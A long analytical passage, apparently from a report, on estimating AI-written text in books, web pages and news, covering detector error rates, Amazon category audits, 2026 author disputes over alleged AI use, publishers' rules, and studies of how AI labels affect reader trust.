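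Pangram reports the 0.04% false-positive rate for whole texts in its own tests, so it is only a stand-in for the rate per window. If the rate per window is the same, about 90.5% of purely human novels would have no flags. Since 62.9% of the sampled novels had none, about 69.5% of the sample would be purely human. The difference, 6.6% of the sample, would be human novels in the "light" band and would make up nearly two-fifths of it. At an error rate of 0.1% per window, false flags alone could account for the entire band.

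The real share of human novels wrongly placed in the "light" band is probably below one in ten, because false flags are likely to cluster in the work of a few writers whose style resembles a chatbot's. Sales from early 2023 provide a rough check. Few people had had time by then to write and publish a novel with ChatGPT, and books with no AI text took nearly all the sales in the study's sample. If one human novel in ten had landed in the "light" band, that band should have had about a tenth of the sales.

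Most novels in the "light" band in 2026 therefore probably contain some text that a model wrote or polished, but an unknown minority contain none. Stray errors are much less likely to put a novel in the "substantial" band. A novel of 250 windows needs at least 63 flags to enter it, and an error rate of 0.04% produces an average of 0.1. A human novel could reach 63 flags only if its author's ordinary prose repeatedly looked like a model's.

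### Herbal remedies, religion and pet loss

Some categories of books on Amazon have far higher AI shares than the store as a whole. The detector company Originality.ai has audited several of them by scanning the free samples of paperbacks. *82% of Amazon "Herbal Remedies" Books in 2025 Were Likely AI-Written* (Fraiman, 2025) reported the highest share. *63% of All Religious Books on Amazon are Likely AI-Written* (Fraiman, 2026) covered 14 religions and belief systems, and *32% of Books on Pet Loss Available on Amazon are Likely AI* (Fraiman, 2026) included books from as far back as 2010. The company also audited books about success, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon's self help market drowns in AI generated content*.

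| Category | Publication dates | Books scanned | Flagged as AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbal remedies | January–September 2025 | 558 | 82% |
| Success | 31 August–28 November 2025 | 844 | 77% |
| Pet loss | 2025 only | 220 | 67% |
| Religion | mostly January–June 2026 | 2,034 | 63% |

The pet-loss audit is the most useful because it includes books from before ChatGPT. The company flagged 32% of all 882 books, including 261 of the 486 from 2023 to 2025. That leaves about 20 flagged books among the 396 older ones, a false-positive rate of roughly 5%. Epoch AI's test of Originality.ai found a similar rate of about 4%. Correcting for this error rate would lower the herbal figure only from 82% to about 81%.

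The choice of books matters much more. The company scanned only books with an average rating of at least four stars, and a single four-star rating was enough to qualify. Fraiman says that at least four times as many herbal books came out in those nine months as the audit covered. If there were exactly four times as many, the AI-written share of the whole category would be between about 20%, if nobody had used AI for the unscanned books, and about 95%, if AI had written all of them. Neither extreme is likely, but the 82% applies only to the 558 books scanned.

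The religion audit's title also implies a figure for all religious books, but Fraiman left out subjects such as religious art and included only books rated four stars or higher. The shares for individual groups ranged from 78% for witchcraft and paganism to 22% for Satanism. The Satanism group had fewer than 50 books, so chance alone could move its figure by ten percentage points or more.

Originality.ai also sells the tool it recommends to worried readers, and it audited a subject where it expected problems. It chose herbal remedies because bad advice about them can injure people. These audits show how common AI text can become in a niche, but they are a poor guide to the average book.

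Some of the evidence in the herbal audit doesn't depend on a detector. For most of the summer of 2025, the bestselling title in the category was an 85-page handbook, and Fraiman could find no trace of its author, the organisation she claimed to have founded or the four experts who praised it. One buyer complained that the ingredients listed for a blood sugar recipe didn't match the ones in its instructions. The book had 518 reviews averaging 4.7 stars, and only one reviewer suggested that AI had written it.

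### Traditionally published books

Neither of the two main studies shows how much AI text traditional publishers sell. Only about 0.3% of the sampled novels, or around 43 books, came from them. The economists randomly sampled every kind of e-book on Amazon, but they don't report results for traditional publishers separately.

The number of titles doesn't help much in estimating AI use either. Traditional publishers released 6.6% more books in 2025 than in 2024, and 10% more than in 2022, according to Publishers Weekly. The number of new fiction titles for adults fell slightly, to 39,681. Traditional publishers' output hasn't surged like self-publishing, but we wouldn't expect it to even if many of their authors used AI. The number of books they release depends on their editors and budgets, so it won't necessarily rise when authors write faster.

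Surveys of authors are also hard to use for estimating how many new books contain AI text. Reimers and Waldfogel cite one from April 2025 in which 45% of 1,229 authors were using AI in their work and 48% neither used it nor planned to. Most of the authors surveyed were exclusively self-published. Another survey, in November 2025, found that 61% of writers and 42% of fiction authors used AI tools. Someone who uses a chatbot only for research or a marketing blurb could answer yes to either survey without putting any AI text in a book.

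AI text could plausibly enter traditional publishing because publishers buy successful self-published books. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention that traditional publishers have since picked up a few of the novels in their sample, but they don't say whether any contained AI text. About a tenth of the sample's bestselling novels had substantial AI text, so an editor who looks for new authors among self-published hits is likely to come across some of it.

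## What a detector result proves about a single book

An editor who scans a manuscript and gets a flag wants to know how likely it is that a model wrote the text. The detector's error rates can't answer that without a base rate. Suppose publishers receive 10,000 manuscripts. A detector wrongly flags 0.5% of the human ones, the cap that Jabarian and Imas used to compare products, and misses 5% of the AI ones. How far to trust a flag then depends on how many of the 10,000 are AI-written:

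| AI-written manuscripts | AI manuscripts flagged | Human manuscripts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (20%) | 1,900 | 40 | 98% |
| 500 (5%) | 475 | 48 | 91% |
| 100 (1%) | 95 | 50 | 66% |

When there are fewer AI manuscripts, the detector catches fewer, but the number of human authors it wrongly flags hardly changes.

Odds are easier to work with for a single book. A flag multiplies the odds that a model wrote the text by 0.95 / 0.005, or 190. If an editor put the chance at 1% before the scan, the flag raises the odds from 1:99 to 190:99, which is the 66% in the bottom row. The starting figure can be the editor's own estimate, and it can reasonably be well above 1% if readers have complained for months that a novel sounds like a chatbot. But the readers and the detector may be reacting to the same quirks of style, and the editor would then be counting some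 of the evidence twice.

A false-positive rate of 0.5% is probably too high for Pangram. The company puts its rate at about one in 10,000, according to the Atlantic's *America Has a Pangram Problem*. At that rate, a flag is right 99% of the time even if only one manuscript in a hundred is AI-written. Outside tests have found rates between roughly one in 10,000, for old webpages, and one in 1,000, for newspaper opinion pieces. At one in 1,000, that figure falls to 91%.

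### What the sum leaves out

The calculation assumes that all human authors are equally likely to be falsely flagged. But the average false-flag rate could also be 0.5% if the detector never flags 99 writers in a hundred and flags the hundredth 50% of the time because her prose resembles a chatbot's. For her, a flag multiplies the odds that the book is AI-written by only 0.95 / 0.5, or 1.9, which raises a 1% probability to about 2%.

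An editor can check whether an author's natural style triggers the detector by scanning books the author published before ChatGPT. If the detector passes those and flags the new one, the author's style probably isn't the cause. The journalist Vauhini Vara ran a similar check in October on the story that won the 2026 Caine Prize for African short fiction, scanning it along with the writer's other work and every earlier winner, according to Literary Hub's *Is It or Isn't It?* (2026). Debut novelists often have no earlier books to compare.

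A detector result is also weaker evidence if somebody picked it from many scans. A person who scans 200 human-written novels at a false-positive rate of 0.5% should expect one false flag, and if they post only that one, nobody sees the 199 passes. Repeat scans of a single text cause a similar problem, because an accuser or an author can keep scanning until they get a score they like. *The Case Against AI Detectors*, a page of advice for university teachers from Bowdoin's Hastings Initiative, cites a 2025 study in which detectors often gave the same text very different scores on different runs.

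Detectors also disagree with one another, and a majority vote is a bad way to settle the disagreement. If a weak detector misses half of all AI text (an invented figure), a pass from it only halves the odds that a model wrote the book. Two such passes would outvote one flag from the detector in the table, but the three results together would still multiply the odds by about 47, or by more if the weak detectors tend to miss the same texts.

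A flag also doesn't show whether a model wrote the text or polished a person's draft, although publishers' rules usually treat these differently. At the rates Karr and colleagues found for academic abstracts, a Pangram flag raises the odds that a model wrote the text rather than polished it by a factor of only 97/64, or about 1.5.

### The disputes of 2026

Readers were the first to suspect AI use in *Shy Girl*, the horror novel that Hachette cancelled in March, and had complained about its prose for months, according to Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026). The publishing consultant Thad McIlroy assembled evidence, and the *New York Times* took it up. Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, ran a test that classed 78% of the text as AI-generated. The *Times*'s own analysis found gaps in logic and too many melodramatic adjectives,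 as The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books* recounts. Hachette cancelled the book a day after the *Times* approached it, according to Newser's *Horror Novel Canceled After Allegations That It Was AI-Generated* (2026). A Hachette spokeswoman said the company had investigated for weeks.

Mia Ballard denies using AI herself. She says someone who edited the earlier, self-published version used it without her knowledge, and that she is pursuing legal action. Accounts differ on whether this person was a friend or a hired editor. Pangram could be right about the prose even if her account is true, because a scan can't show who used the model or whether the author knew. McIlroy himself wrote that Hachette had cancelled the book without giving Ballard a chance to defend herself in public.

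Jerry Falade lost his book deal without any detector result from the agents who ended it. Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in chemistry at a university in Dallas, had sold a crime novel, *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, and a second book to Macmillan's Minotaur imprint for a reported $2.4 million after a 14-way auction. On 29 July his agents at Europa Content withdrew the novel. They told publishers they were "no longer able to authenticate" how the manuscript had developed, according to Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026). His agent, Marc Gerald, said the agency had not run a detector because it found Falade's explanation credible at the time, and the agency indicated that parts of his account had since changed. These details come from SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026), an unsigned blog post that quotes both men.

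Some trade publications said they had put the novel through Pangram. Falade says that a journalist also submitted it to detection software without his consent, and that the resulting report listed 46 em dashes and 18 sentences of the form "not X, but Y". Those counts prove very little, because at the rates Pew found on webpages in early 2026, 80,000 words would contain about 90 em dashes and 19 contrasts of a similar kind. The counts are ordinary if the report covered a whole novel of that length, and would look high only if it covered a few chapters.

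Falade denies that AI wrote the book and calls the accusations racially motivated. He says he ran an open model on his own computer for research, and he cites time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages as evidence of his work. Nobody has published a finding that a model wrote the novel.

Simon & Schuster, by contrast, kept *Daggermouth*, a dystopian romance that H.M. Wolfe first self-published. In July the Atlantic reported that the book had hallmarks of AI use, citing the study in which Chakrabarty and colleagues ran it through Pangram. Wolfe denies it and says generative AI doesn't belong in the writing process. A spokesperson for the publisher said that nobody should draw conclusions from tools known to produce false positives and that the company stands by Wolfe, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. The book has regularly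 topped bestseller lists, and Chakrabarty suggested that its sales explain the decision. They may well have helped, but Ballard, unlike Wolfe, had also acknowledged that AI was used on her text.

Thélyson Orélien, a Haitian-Canadian poet, lost his place on the long list for the Prix Goncourt, France's best-known literary prize, in September after a pseudonymous account on X posted a Pangram result rating his novel, *C'était ça ou mourir*, 100% AI-generated. He denies the claim and says he drafted the book in 2019, according to Entangled Text's *Prize-winning French novelist dropped from Goncourt list over AI claims* (2026), a news item from a company that sells AI writing software. Separate plagiarism claims also counted against him, and by mid-October he had stopped gathering evidence that he had not used AI, according to Entangled Text's *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not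 written with AI* (2026).

His Canadian publisher, Les Éditions du Boréal, then ended its relationship with him. An outside analysis had found AI-related markers in the metadata of some of his files, according to Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author over alleged AI use* (2026). These markers are better evidence than a detector score because they come from the files themselves. But metadata can show that an AI program handled a file without showing which sentences the program wrote, and Boréal said it could not establish how AI had been used and might never know. The German publisher Rowohlt cancelled its edition, planned for spring 2027, citing undisclosed AI use (Entangled Text, *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel*, 2026).

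In the most recent case, a British publisher ran *Wild Horse Country*, a love story by Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, through the paid version of Pangram in November, after the novel had already sold in several countries. The publisher was reportedly Cornerstone, part of Penguin Random House. O'Connor Mertens's agent, Sara O'Keefe, had asked her about AI before signing her, and had run portions of the novel through Grammarly's and Winston's AI checkers, which both rated them human. O'Connor Mertens showed O'Keefe eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plot plans. O'Keefe dropped her anyway, suspended all pending deals and said she would unwind the completed ones, according to a letter from O'Keefe that Kathleen Schmidt reprinted on Substack.

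O'Connor Mertens says she used Grammarly for punctuation, grammar and formatting, and denies that a language model had any part in her prose. The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* carries her statement repeating that her drafts, handwritten notes and research show she wrote the book. The letter calls Pangram's result "very concerning" but gives no percentage, and nobody has published the scan. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the flagged passages are whole chapters or scattered sentences that grammar software might have reworked. The two passes don't prove much either, since O'Keefe tested only parts of the book.

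### What publishers and agents now require

Many book contracts have the author promise that the manuscript is original, so undisclosed AI text may breach them, according to the Authors Guild's *AG Updates AI Best Practices for Writers*. Penguin Random House relies on such wording and trains its editors to discuss AI use with authors. An executive at another of the five biggest American publishers told the Wall Street Journal that the company had decided against adding AI-specific wording because the technology changes too fast. Agents may be stricter. O'Keefe's agency agreement forbids using AI for anything beyond background research.

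Kill Zone (2026), a writers' blog, quotes an Authors Guild model clause that requires authors to disclose AI-generated text and limits it to a trivial amount or 5%. In an 80,000-word novel, 5% is 4,000 words, or 12 to 13 of the 250 windows that a detector like Pangram might score. Random errors would almost never produce that many flags. But the clause limits generated text, and some flags could be for passages that AI only polished, so a score of 8% would not establish a breach.

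Copyright is the main commercial reason for these rules. American law does not protect text that a machine wrote without enough human authorship, so a publisher that pays for exclusive rights to such a text may not get them. The literary agent Vicky Weber asks on her submission form whether AI created any of the material, and the form blocks writers who answer yes. It had blocked about 25 when she spoke to the publishing reporter Jane Friedman for *Agents and Publishers Confront AI Use in Submissions*. Writers who used a chatbot only for ideas may answer no. Anyone blocked can change the answer and submit again, so the form mostly stops writers who are honest about using AI.

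Scanning has spread quickly. Soon after the *Shy Girl* cancellation, Friedman believed that no large commercial publisher routinely ran manuscripts through detectors, although some publishers used a score to open a conversation with an author. By September, Penguin Random House had said publicly that it used detection software. In *Writers' AI Fears Often Run Ahead of the Facts*, Friedman (2026) guessed that many other publishers used it without saying so. Some agents now scan manuscripts too, others reject anyone who uses AI even for research, and some prefer not to ask.

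### What drafts and timestamps can show

Authors suspected of using AI usually offer their drafts as evidence. The value of drafts depends on how much more likely an honest author is to have them than one who used AI, and the difference may be small. Friedman (2026), in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing*, points out that many writers load notes and a stalled manuscript into a chatbot and ask it to repair a plot hole, improve the pacing or write a better ending, rather than generating a novel from one prompt. A writer who did that from the fourth draft onwards would still have a full set of drafts and notes to show.

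Suppose that 90% of honest authors and 60% of authors who used AI could produce a convincing set of drafts (both figures are invented). Producing the drafts then multiplies the odds of AI use by 0.6 / 0.9, or two-thirds, and the editor who was 66% sure after the flag is now 56% sure. If the author has no drafts, the odds are multiplied by 0.4 / 0.1, or four, and the editor becomes 88% sure. So having drafts does little to clear an author, but lacking them can greatly increase suspicion, even of honest writers who overwrite a single file.

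A draft emailed to a friend is much stronger evidence than a file on the author's computer, because the email's date is stored on somebody else's server, while a file's timestamp depends on a clock the author can change. If Orélien had emailed a copy in 2019 that contained most of the published sentences, it would almost settle the question of whether AI wrote the novel, because no model available then could have done so. Dated messages about the plot, such as the ones Falade cites, show that an author was working on the story at the time but not where the wording came from.

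An editor could also scan each draft and compare the results. The author would need to explain flagged passages that appear suddenly and fully polished in the seventh draft, while passages that grew through many small changes would count in the author's favour. The comparison can also count against the author, as it may have for Orélien. Friedman reports that Boréal's evidence came from early versions of Orélien's manuscript.

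Several companies, including Workings, Blindproof and Human Ink, sell software that logs a writer's typing and revisions. WIRED reported in November that such a record can't rule out AI use, according to the Chinese-language summary in 凤凰网's *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026). Spero told the magazine that a person can copy out a chatbot's text by hand or have a program imitate the typing. People who write their own text also move between documents and dictate notes on their phones, which leaves gaps in their logs.

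### Whether a flag is reason enough to act

Friedman thinks most complaints about accuracy are out of date. In her experience, the people who complain usually don't use Pangram, use only its free version, or test a couple of thousand words at most, whereas editors have a whole manuscript to scan. Requarth, a critic of the company, has partly changed position. After reading the technical literature and talking to independent computer scientists, Requarth added a correction to *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* in April 2026 and now accepts that Pangram is quite accurate on fully AI-generated text.

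The Authors Guild's *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* (2026) reports every score that five detectors gave ten of the Guild's own articles from 2022 or earlier. Pangram gave all ten 0%, Originality.ai gave none more than 1%, and Grammarly's highest score was 9%. ZeroGPT's scores ran from 5% to 76%, including 66% for an obituary of Joan Didion. Sidekicker.ai rated every article at least 71% AI. Ten articles are too few to measure a low error rate, and since the Guild tested no AI text, the results don't show how much of it each tool misses. They do show that an accusation based on "an AI detector" can't be evaluated unless the accuser names the product.

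The Guild nonetheless advises publishers never to rely on detectors alone, and says that cancelling a contract solely because of a detector result would be a material breach. It wants publishers to disclose their methods and give authors a full chance to respond. One of its arguments is that polished human prose resembles a model's output because models learned from such prose. The Guild's own test weakens that argument, at least for Pangram, which classified all ten articles as human-written even though they are polished professional prose. The demand for a fair hearing is much harder to dismiss, because an accused author has no detailed reasoning to rebut. Spero has called his detector essentially a black box that can't explain in detail why it flagged a text, according to The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*.

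Prize organisers have been more cautious than publishers about detector results. Pangram rated one of the five winning stories in the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize 100% AI-generated. The prize's organisers and *Granta*, which published the story, stood by it, though the Commonwealth Foundation said it was reviewing its selection process. Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize's trustees, responded to Vara's report by asking for "proof that does not come from a machine" and said she would start by believing the writer. She also noted that the accusers were not African. None of the bias studies described earlier looked at African fiction, so nobody knows whether detectors make more mistakes on it.

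Non-fiction sometimes contains evidence of AI use that doesn't depend on style. In May the *New York Times* found more than half a dozen invented or misattributed quotations in Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI. Rosenbaum, who had credited language models in the acknowledgements, accepted that the quotations were wrong and called the errors accidental. An editor can find such errors by checking quotations and sources, without having to prove what caused them.

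Even with an accurate scan, the publisher must decide how much AI text is too much. In *Awards Have Difficult Decisions to Make Regarding AI*, Friedman asks whether a work that Pangram rates 23% AI-assisted should be disqualified, and who would choose the cutoff. She expects outright bans on AI to disappear eventually for this reason.

As far as Friedman knew, by late November no author had sued a publisher, an agent or a detector company over one of these cancellations. Lawsuits are slow and expensive, and discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents, would be hard on an author. It could also turn up the author's saved conversations with a chatbot, which are evidence that a scan can't supply.

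## How AI writing affects readers' trust in published text

Few readers see a detector's results, and very little AI text is labeled, but readers still form beliefs about who wrote what they read. Researchers have measured fairly well how those beliefs affect readers' judgement of a text. The evidence on whether AI text is less accurate than human text is mixed. The concern that readers will come to distrust human writing too is based mostly on surveys and conjecture.

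### What an AI label does to a text

Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants for *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. Two groups read and rated the same poem or story, but one group believed that an AI model had written it and the other that a person had. The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, a summary from Berg's business school, Michigan Ross.

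In one experiment, 2,753 people rated their enjoyment of a story from 1 to 7. The average was about 5.2 among those who thought a person had written it and 4.8 among those who thought ChatGPT had. The effect was small, since a random reader from the first group would have enjoyed the story more than one from the second only about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. In another experiment, with 864 people, the authorship label made no significant difference to what they were willing to pay.

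Five prize-winning stories from 2018 to 2022, presumably written without AI, lost 0.39 points of appeal when readers were told that a model had written them. They lost the same amount when readers were told that a person had written them with a model's help. Readers seem to draw little distinction between the two, so an author who admits to getting help from a chatbot may lose as much appeal as one who admits that a chatbot wrote the text.

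Raj and colleagues tried several ways to shrink the penalty, such as giving the AI a name and a personality, and none worked reliably. Their best explanation is that readers find AI work less authentic, since the penalty disappeared when they compared readers who found a text equally authentic. But the same readers rated both the story and its authenticity, so disliking a story may also have made it seem less authentic. The experiments ended in June 2024, and readers may have become more used to AI since then.

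*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), a newer and much smaller experiment, found no reliable penalty. In it, 254 Americans each read one of two 200-word stories that Claude had written, credited to a human author, to Claude or to no one.

| Author shown | Average rating (1–7) | Typical guess at writing time |
|---|---|---|
| A human writer | 4.72 | 148 minutes |
| None | 4.37 | 75 minutes |
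| Claude | 4.52 | 6 minutes |

The differences in ratings could be due to chance, but the story scored 4% lower under Claude's name than under a human name, close to the 6.2% penalty in the larger study. Todasco and Cesare had only 254 readers, too few to distinguish a penalty of that size from none, so the two studies don't really conflict. The label had a far larger effect on perceived effort, and readers who thought a story had taken longer to write also enjoyed it more.

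Readers who disliked AI were less willing to recommend the story under Claude's name, while those who liked AI showed little or no such reluctance. The researchers dropped 43 of the 300 participants because they could not remember the author they had been given, although the name had appeared directly above the story. A label in the small print of a shop listing would probably have even less effect.

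### Disclosure in news and at work

The amount of detail in an AI label seems to affect readers' trust in news. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared short and detailed notes about how a newsroom had used AI. Trust fell only with the detailed notes, but both kinds made readers check the article's sources more often, which is arguably the purpose of a label. About two-thirds of participants said they preferred the detailed version. Earlier research reviewed in the paper found that people rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate whether or not they were true. Those researchers thought readers took the label to mean that no human had supervised the work.

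Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and in every one, people who disclosed using AI in their jobs were trusted less, as Ober reported in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (2025). Students had 16% less trust in a professor who graded with AI, investors had 18% less trust in a firm whose advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients had 20% less trust in graphic designers who disclosed it. Trust also fell when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had checked it. These figures measure trust in a person or company, so they aren't directly comparable with the 6.2% for stories.

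Some experiments have found that labeling text as AI-generated has no effect. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which the label made no significant difference for either human or AI text. A label that lowers trust may not protect readers from being persuaded. Russell and colleagues cite research in which labels often failed to make AI messages less persuasive.

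### When readers don't know

The LinkedIn study also showed participants unlabeled posts that a model had actually altered, and they trusted these no less than human-written ones. The researchers warn that a model can make a post seem more credible by adding unchecked material, because readers can't tell where it came from. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) found that AI-written posts did well, but this association doesn't establish that the AI text was the reason.

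In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), readers who knew nothing about any AI involvement judged more than 10,000 paragraphs on 29 qualities, including the writer's personality, emotions and political opinions. The researchers concluded that AI help distorts how readers see the writer. That could matter a great deal on a newspaper's opinion page, where readers want to know what a particular person thinks.

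Readers can prefer AI-written fiction to human writing in blind comparisons. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty and colleagues had language models and trained writers imitate well-known authors, then asked readers to compare the passages. Readers preferred the AI version's style for 29 of 30 authors and its overall quality for 28. The AI passage won 98% of the style comparisons for Roxane Gay but only 18% for Tony Tulathimutte. On quality, it won 49% for both Kazuo Ishiguro and Min Jin Lee, effectively a tie.

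Each author's figure is based on 72 judgements, so anything between about 40% and 60% could easily be chance. General readers with a college education made 63 of the 72, and expert readers with a master's degree in creative writing made the other nine. The models had received extra training on each author's books. When the researchers simply asked an ordinary chatbot to imitate the author, the expert readers strongly preferred the human writers. The result therefore shows how good a model can get when trained on one writer, not that readers prefer typical chatbot prose. Detectors flagged very little of the specially trained models' text.

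A passage is also much easier to write well than a book. Nobody has run a comparable blind test on whole novels, where readers would notice a plot that goes nowhere or a character who changes for no reason. The lower sales of self-published novels with substantial AI text may reflect such flaws, or the many other differences between authors who use AI and those who don't.

### Why writers stay silent

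Together, these results give writers a strong reason not to disclose AI use. Readers mostly can't recognise AI text and often like it, but they like it less once they know AI wrote it. If disclosure always loses an author 6% of readers' goodwill and later exposure loses 30% (an invented figure), staying silent loses less on average when the chance of exposure is below 20%. For the author of an obscure e-book, the chance must be far lower.

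Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when someone else revealed the AI use, for instance with a detector, than when the user disclosed it. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* describes the resulting choice between disclosing and risking a backlash, or keeping quiet and risking something worse. Keeping quiet is riskier for well-known authors because thousands of suspicious readers may examine their prose, and the publishers' cancellations of 2026 will have made exposure more damaging for them.

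Writers behave much as this reasoning predicts. Disclosure was rare in the newspaper study and absent from the sample of self-published novels, so readers can infer almost nothing about AI use from a missing label. Writers who used a chatbot only to tidy a few paragraphs perhaps have the strongest reason not to disclose it, because readers may not believe that was all it did.

Compulsory labels might change how people use AI as well as whether they admit using it. *The Indirect Disclosure Effect* studies people making pictures with an image generator. It argues that people who expect a label worry that audiences won't recognise their own creative contribution, and so change how they work with the tool. Writers may respond the same way, but the experiments didn't include any.

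### Is AI text less accurate?

A penalty for AI text would be reasonable if such text were less reliable. Dolezal and colleagues tested six common beliefs about AI text on the web. They surveyed about 300 American adults on whether they agreed with each belief, then checked whether their own monthly samples of webpages had changed in the way it described as the AI share rose.

| Belief about what happens as AI text spreads | Agreed | Correlation with the AI share | Statistically significant? |
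|---|---|---|---|
| The range of ideas shrinks | 60.9% | 0.47 | Yes |
| Factual errors become more common | 75.1% | −0.19 | No |
| Writing becomes artificially cheerful | 72.0% | 0.56 | Yes |
| Articles link to fewer sources | 69.9% | −0.12 | No |
| Texts get longer but contain less | 60.7% | −0.02 | No |
| Individual styles disappear | 83.0% | 0.24 | No |

The 75.1% may be a misprint, because the three published shares for that question (agree, neutral and disagree) add up to 110%. Even if the figure is ten points too high, it would still be a large majority. People who rarely used AI, or who viewed it negatively, were more likely to hold these beliefs. Dolezal told an interviewer that the study's most surprising result was the lack of a link between AI text and errors, according to The Star's *Artificial Internet* (2026).

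It is also the weakest test in the study. Fifty people each checked claims from five pages, so they covered at most 250 pages from nearly three years, or seven or eight a month. A model picked out at most five checkable claims from each page, so the error rate for a month is based on fewer than 40 claims.

Suppose 5% of the claims on human pages are wrong and 10% of those on AI pages. As the AI share grew from zero to 35%, the overall error rate would rise only from 5% to 6.75%. With 40 claims a month, chance alone typically moves the monthly rate by about 3.4 points, so the study would almost certainly miss the trend even though AI pages were twice as unreliable. The result is good evidence that the web's accuracy has not collapsed, but AI pages could still be considerably less accurate than human ones.

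Russell and colleagues found made-up claims in 41% of AI-generated newspaper articles. This can be consistent with the web study because the two studies count different things. If a model invents 2.6% of its factual claims, an article with 20 claims has a 41% chance of containing at least one invention. A difference that small per claim would not show up in the monthly web figures. Far fewer human-written articles contained inventions, but part of that gap could come from weaker editing at the small papers where AI text was more common.

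The two changes that Dolezal and colleagues did find also need careful interpretation. Pages with AI text were 33% more alike in meaning than other pages, but both groups were still very diverse, with similarity scores of 0.070 for AI pages and 0.053 for the others on a scale where 1 means identical. The difference in tone was larger, with AI pages scoring 0.70 for positive sentiment and other pages 0.34. Some of this difference may reflect what people use AI to write, since new product pages would be positive whoever wrote them. The test for disappearing styles compared three-letter sequences, which probably can't capture what readers mean by an author's voice.

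### Invented books, reporters and citations

Individual failures are much easier to establish than error rates. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* and the *Philadelphia Inquirer* printed a summer reading list of 15 books, ten of which did not exist. The list credited made-up novels to real authors, including Isabel Allende and Andy Weir. The freelancer who compiled it for a syndication company admitted that he had used AI and had not checked its output. An editor would have caught the mistake by looking up the titles.

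That August, *Wired* and *Business Insider* were among the publications to remove articles by "Margaux Blanchard", a freelancer who seems not to have existed. An editor became suspicious when Blanchard pitched a story about a Colorado town that he could not find. *Wired* had already published Blanchard's piece about couples who married inside the video game Minecraft. Readers had no way to know anything was wrong, because the byline looked like any other.

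Russell and colleagues found that every article they checked in the *Argonaut* was AI-generated, and they could find no trace of its staff. Other cases are harder to classify, such as AI-written answers in the advice column *Dear Annie* and a human-written article in the *Calexico Chronicle* with a quotation that appeared to be AI-generated. The reporter had probably received the quotation in a statement and copied it in good faith.

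Invented citations have also turned up in scholarly publishing. In 2025 Retraction Watch, a site that tracks problems in research, checked 18 citations in *Mastering Machine Learning*, a textbook from Springer Nature. Two-thirds of them referred to works that did not exist or contained substantial errors. In January 2026 GPTZero reported about 100 invented citations in 51 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Those papers were only about 1% of the 4,841 accepted, but all of them had passed expert review. Readers who see a precise reference usually assume that somebody has looked at the source, but nobody had done so for these invented citations.

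### The pages that AI search engines cite

People who ask a chatbot for information instead of visiting websites can also end up relying on AI text. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 questions about health, politics and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and collected the pages the answers cited. They could extract the text of 19,154 pages, and Pangram classified about 16% of these as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's figure seems to include pages whose text the researchers couldn't extract, so its real share may be closer to Perplexity's.

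The true share could be higher, because Pangram misses some AI text. When Allaham and Diakopoulos tried it on 105 articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as AI-written, it missed 31% of them. At that rate, about 23% of the cited pages would be AI-written. The miss rate may be lower, though, because nobody confirmed that a model had written all 105 articles. With or without this adjustment, the share falls within the range of estimates for English webpages in general. The search engines apparently did little to avoid AI text, but there is no sign that they favoured it.

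Most of these pages came from obscure sites. The 25 sites that the engines cited most often, led by Wikipedia, supplied only 2.9% of the AI-generated pages. The researchers inspected 200 flagged pages, and none disclosed any AI use. They didn't check whether the pages were accurate, so the audit can't show that the answers misled anyone. It does show that a citation in a chatbot's answer doesn't guarantee a human source, and a user would have to open the page to have any chance of noticing that AI wrote it.

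### Suspicion of human writers

Surveys strongly suggest that people dislike the idea of AI-written news. In a 2025 Pew Research Center poll that Russell and colleagues cite, 56% of Americans said they would have less confidence in a news article if they knew AI had written it. In another poll, 76% said it was important to them to be able to tell whether a text was AI-generated. The Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford, found that only 19% of people were comfortable with AI-generated news and 30% with news produced by people and AI together. By June 2026, 49% of American consumers thought generative AI had made content worse, according to a Gartner survey cited in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*.

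These answers describe how people expect to react, which may differ from how they actually react. The first Pew question is about an article they know to be AI-written, but people rarely know this about what they read. Fifty-six per cent also seems high compared with the small penalties in the experiments, though a reader could truthfully report less confidence in an article and rate it only slightly lower.

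Dibia looked for unprompted suspicion in 863 critical reviews (one to three stars) of 78 Amazon bestsellers. Of these reviews, 4.4% accused the book of being AI-written. The share was highest for books about generative AI, at 35.1%, although that is only 13 of 37 reviews. Gardening came second at 5.7%, with reviewers pointing to authors they couldn't trace and pictures that looked AI-generated. Dibia collected the reviews that customers had found most helpful, so the figures describe the criticism that shoppers are most likely to see.

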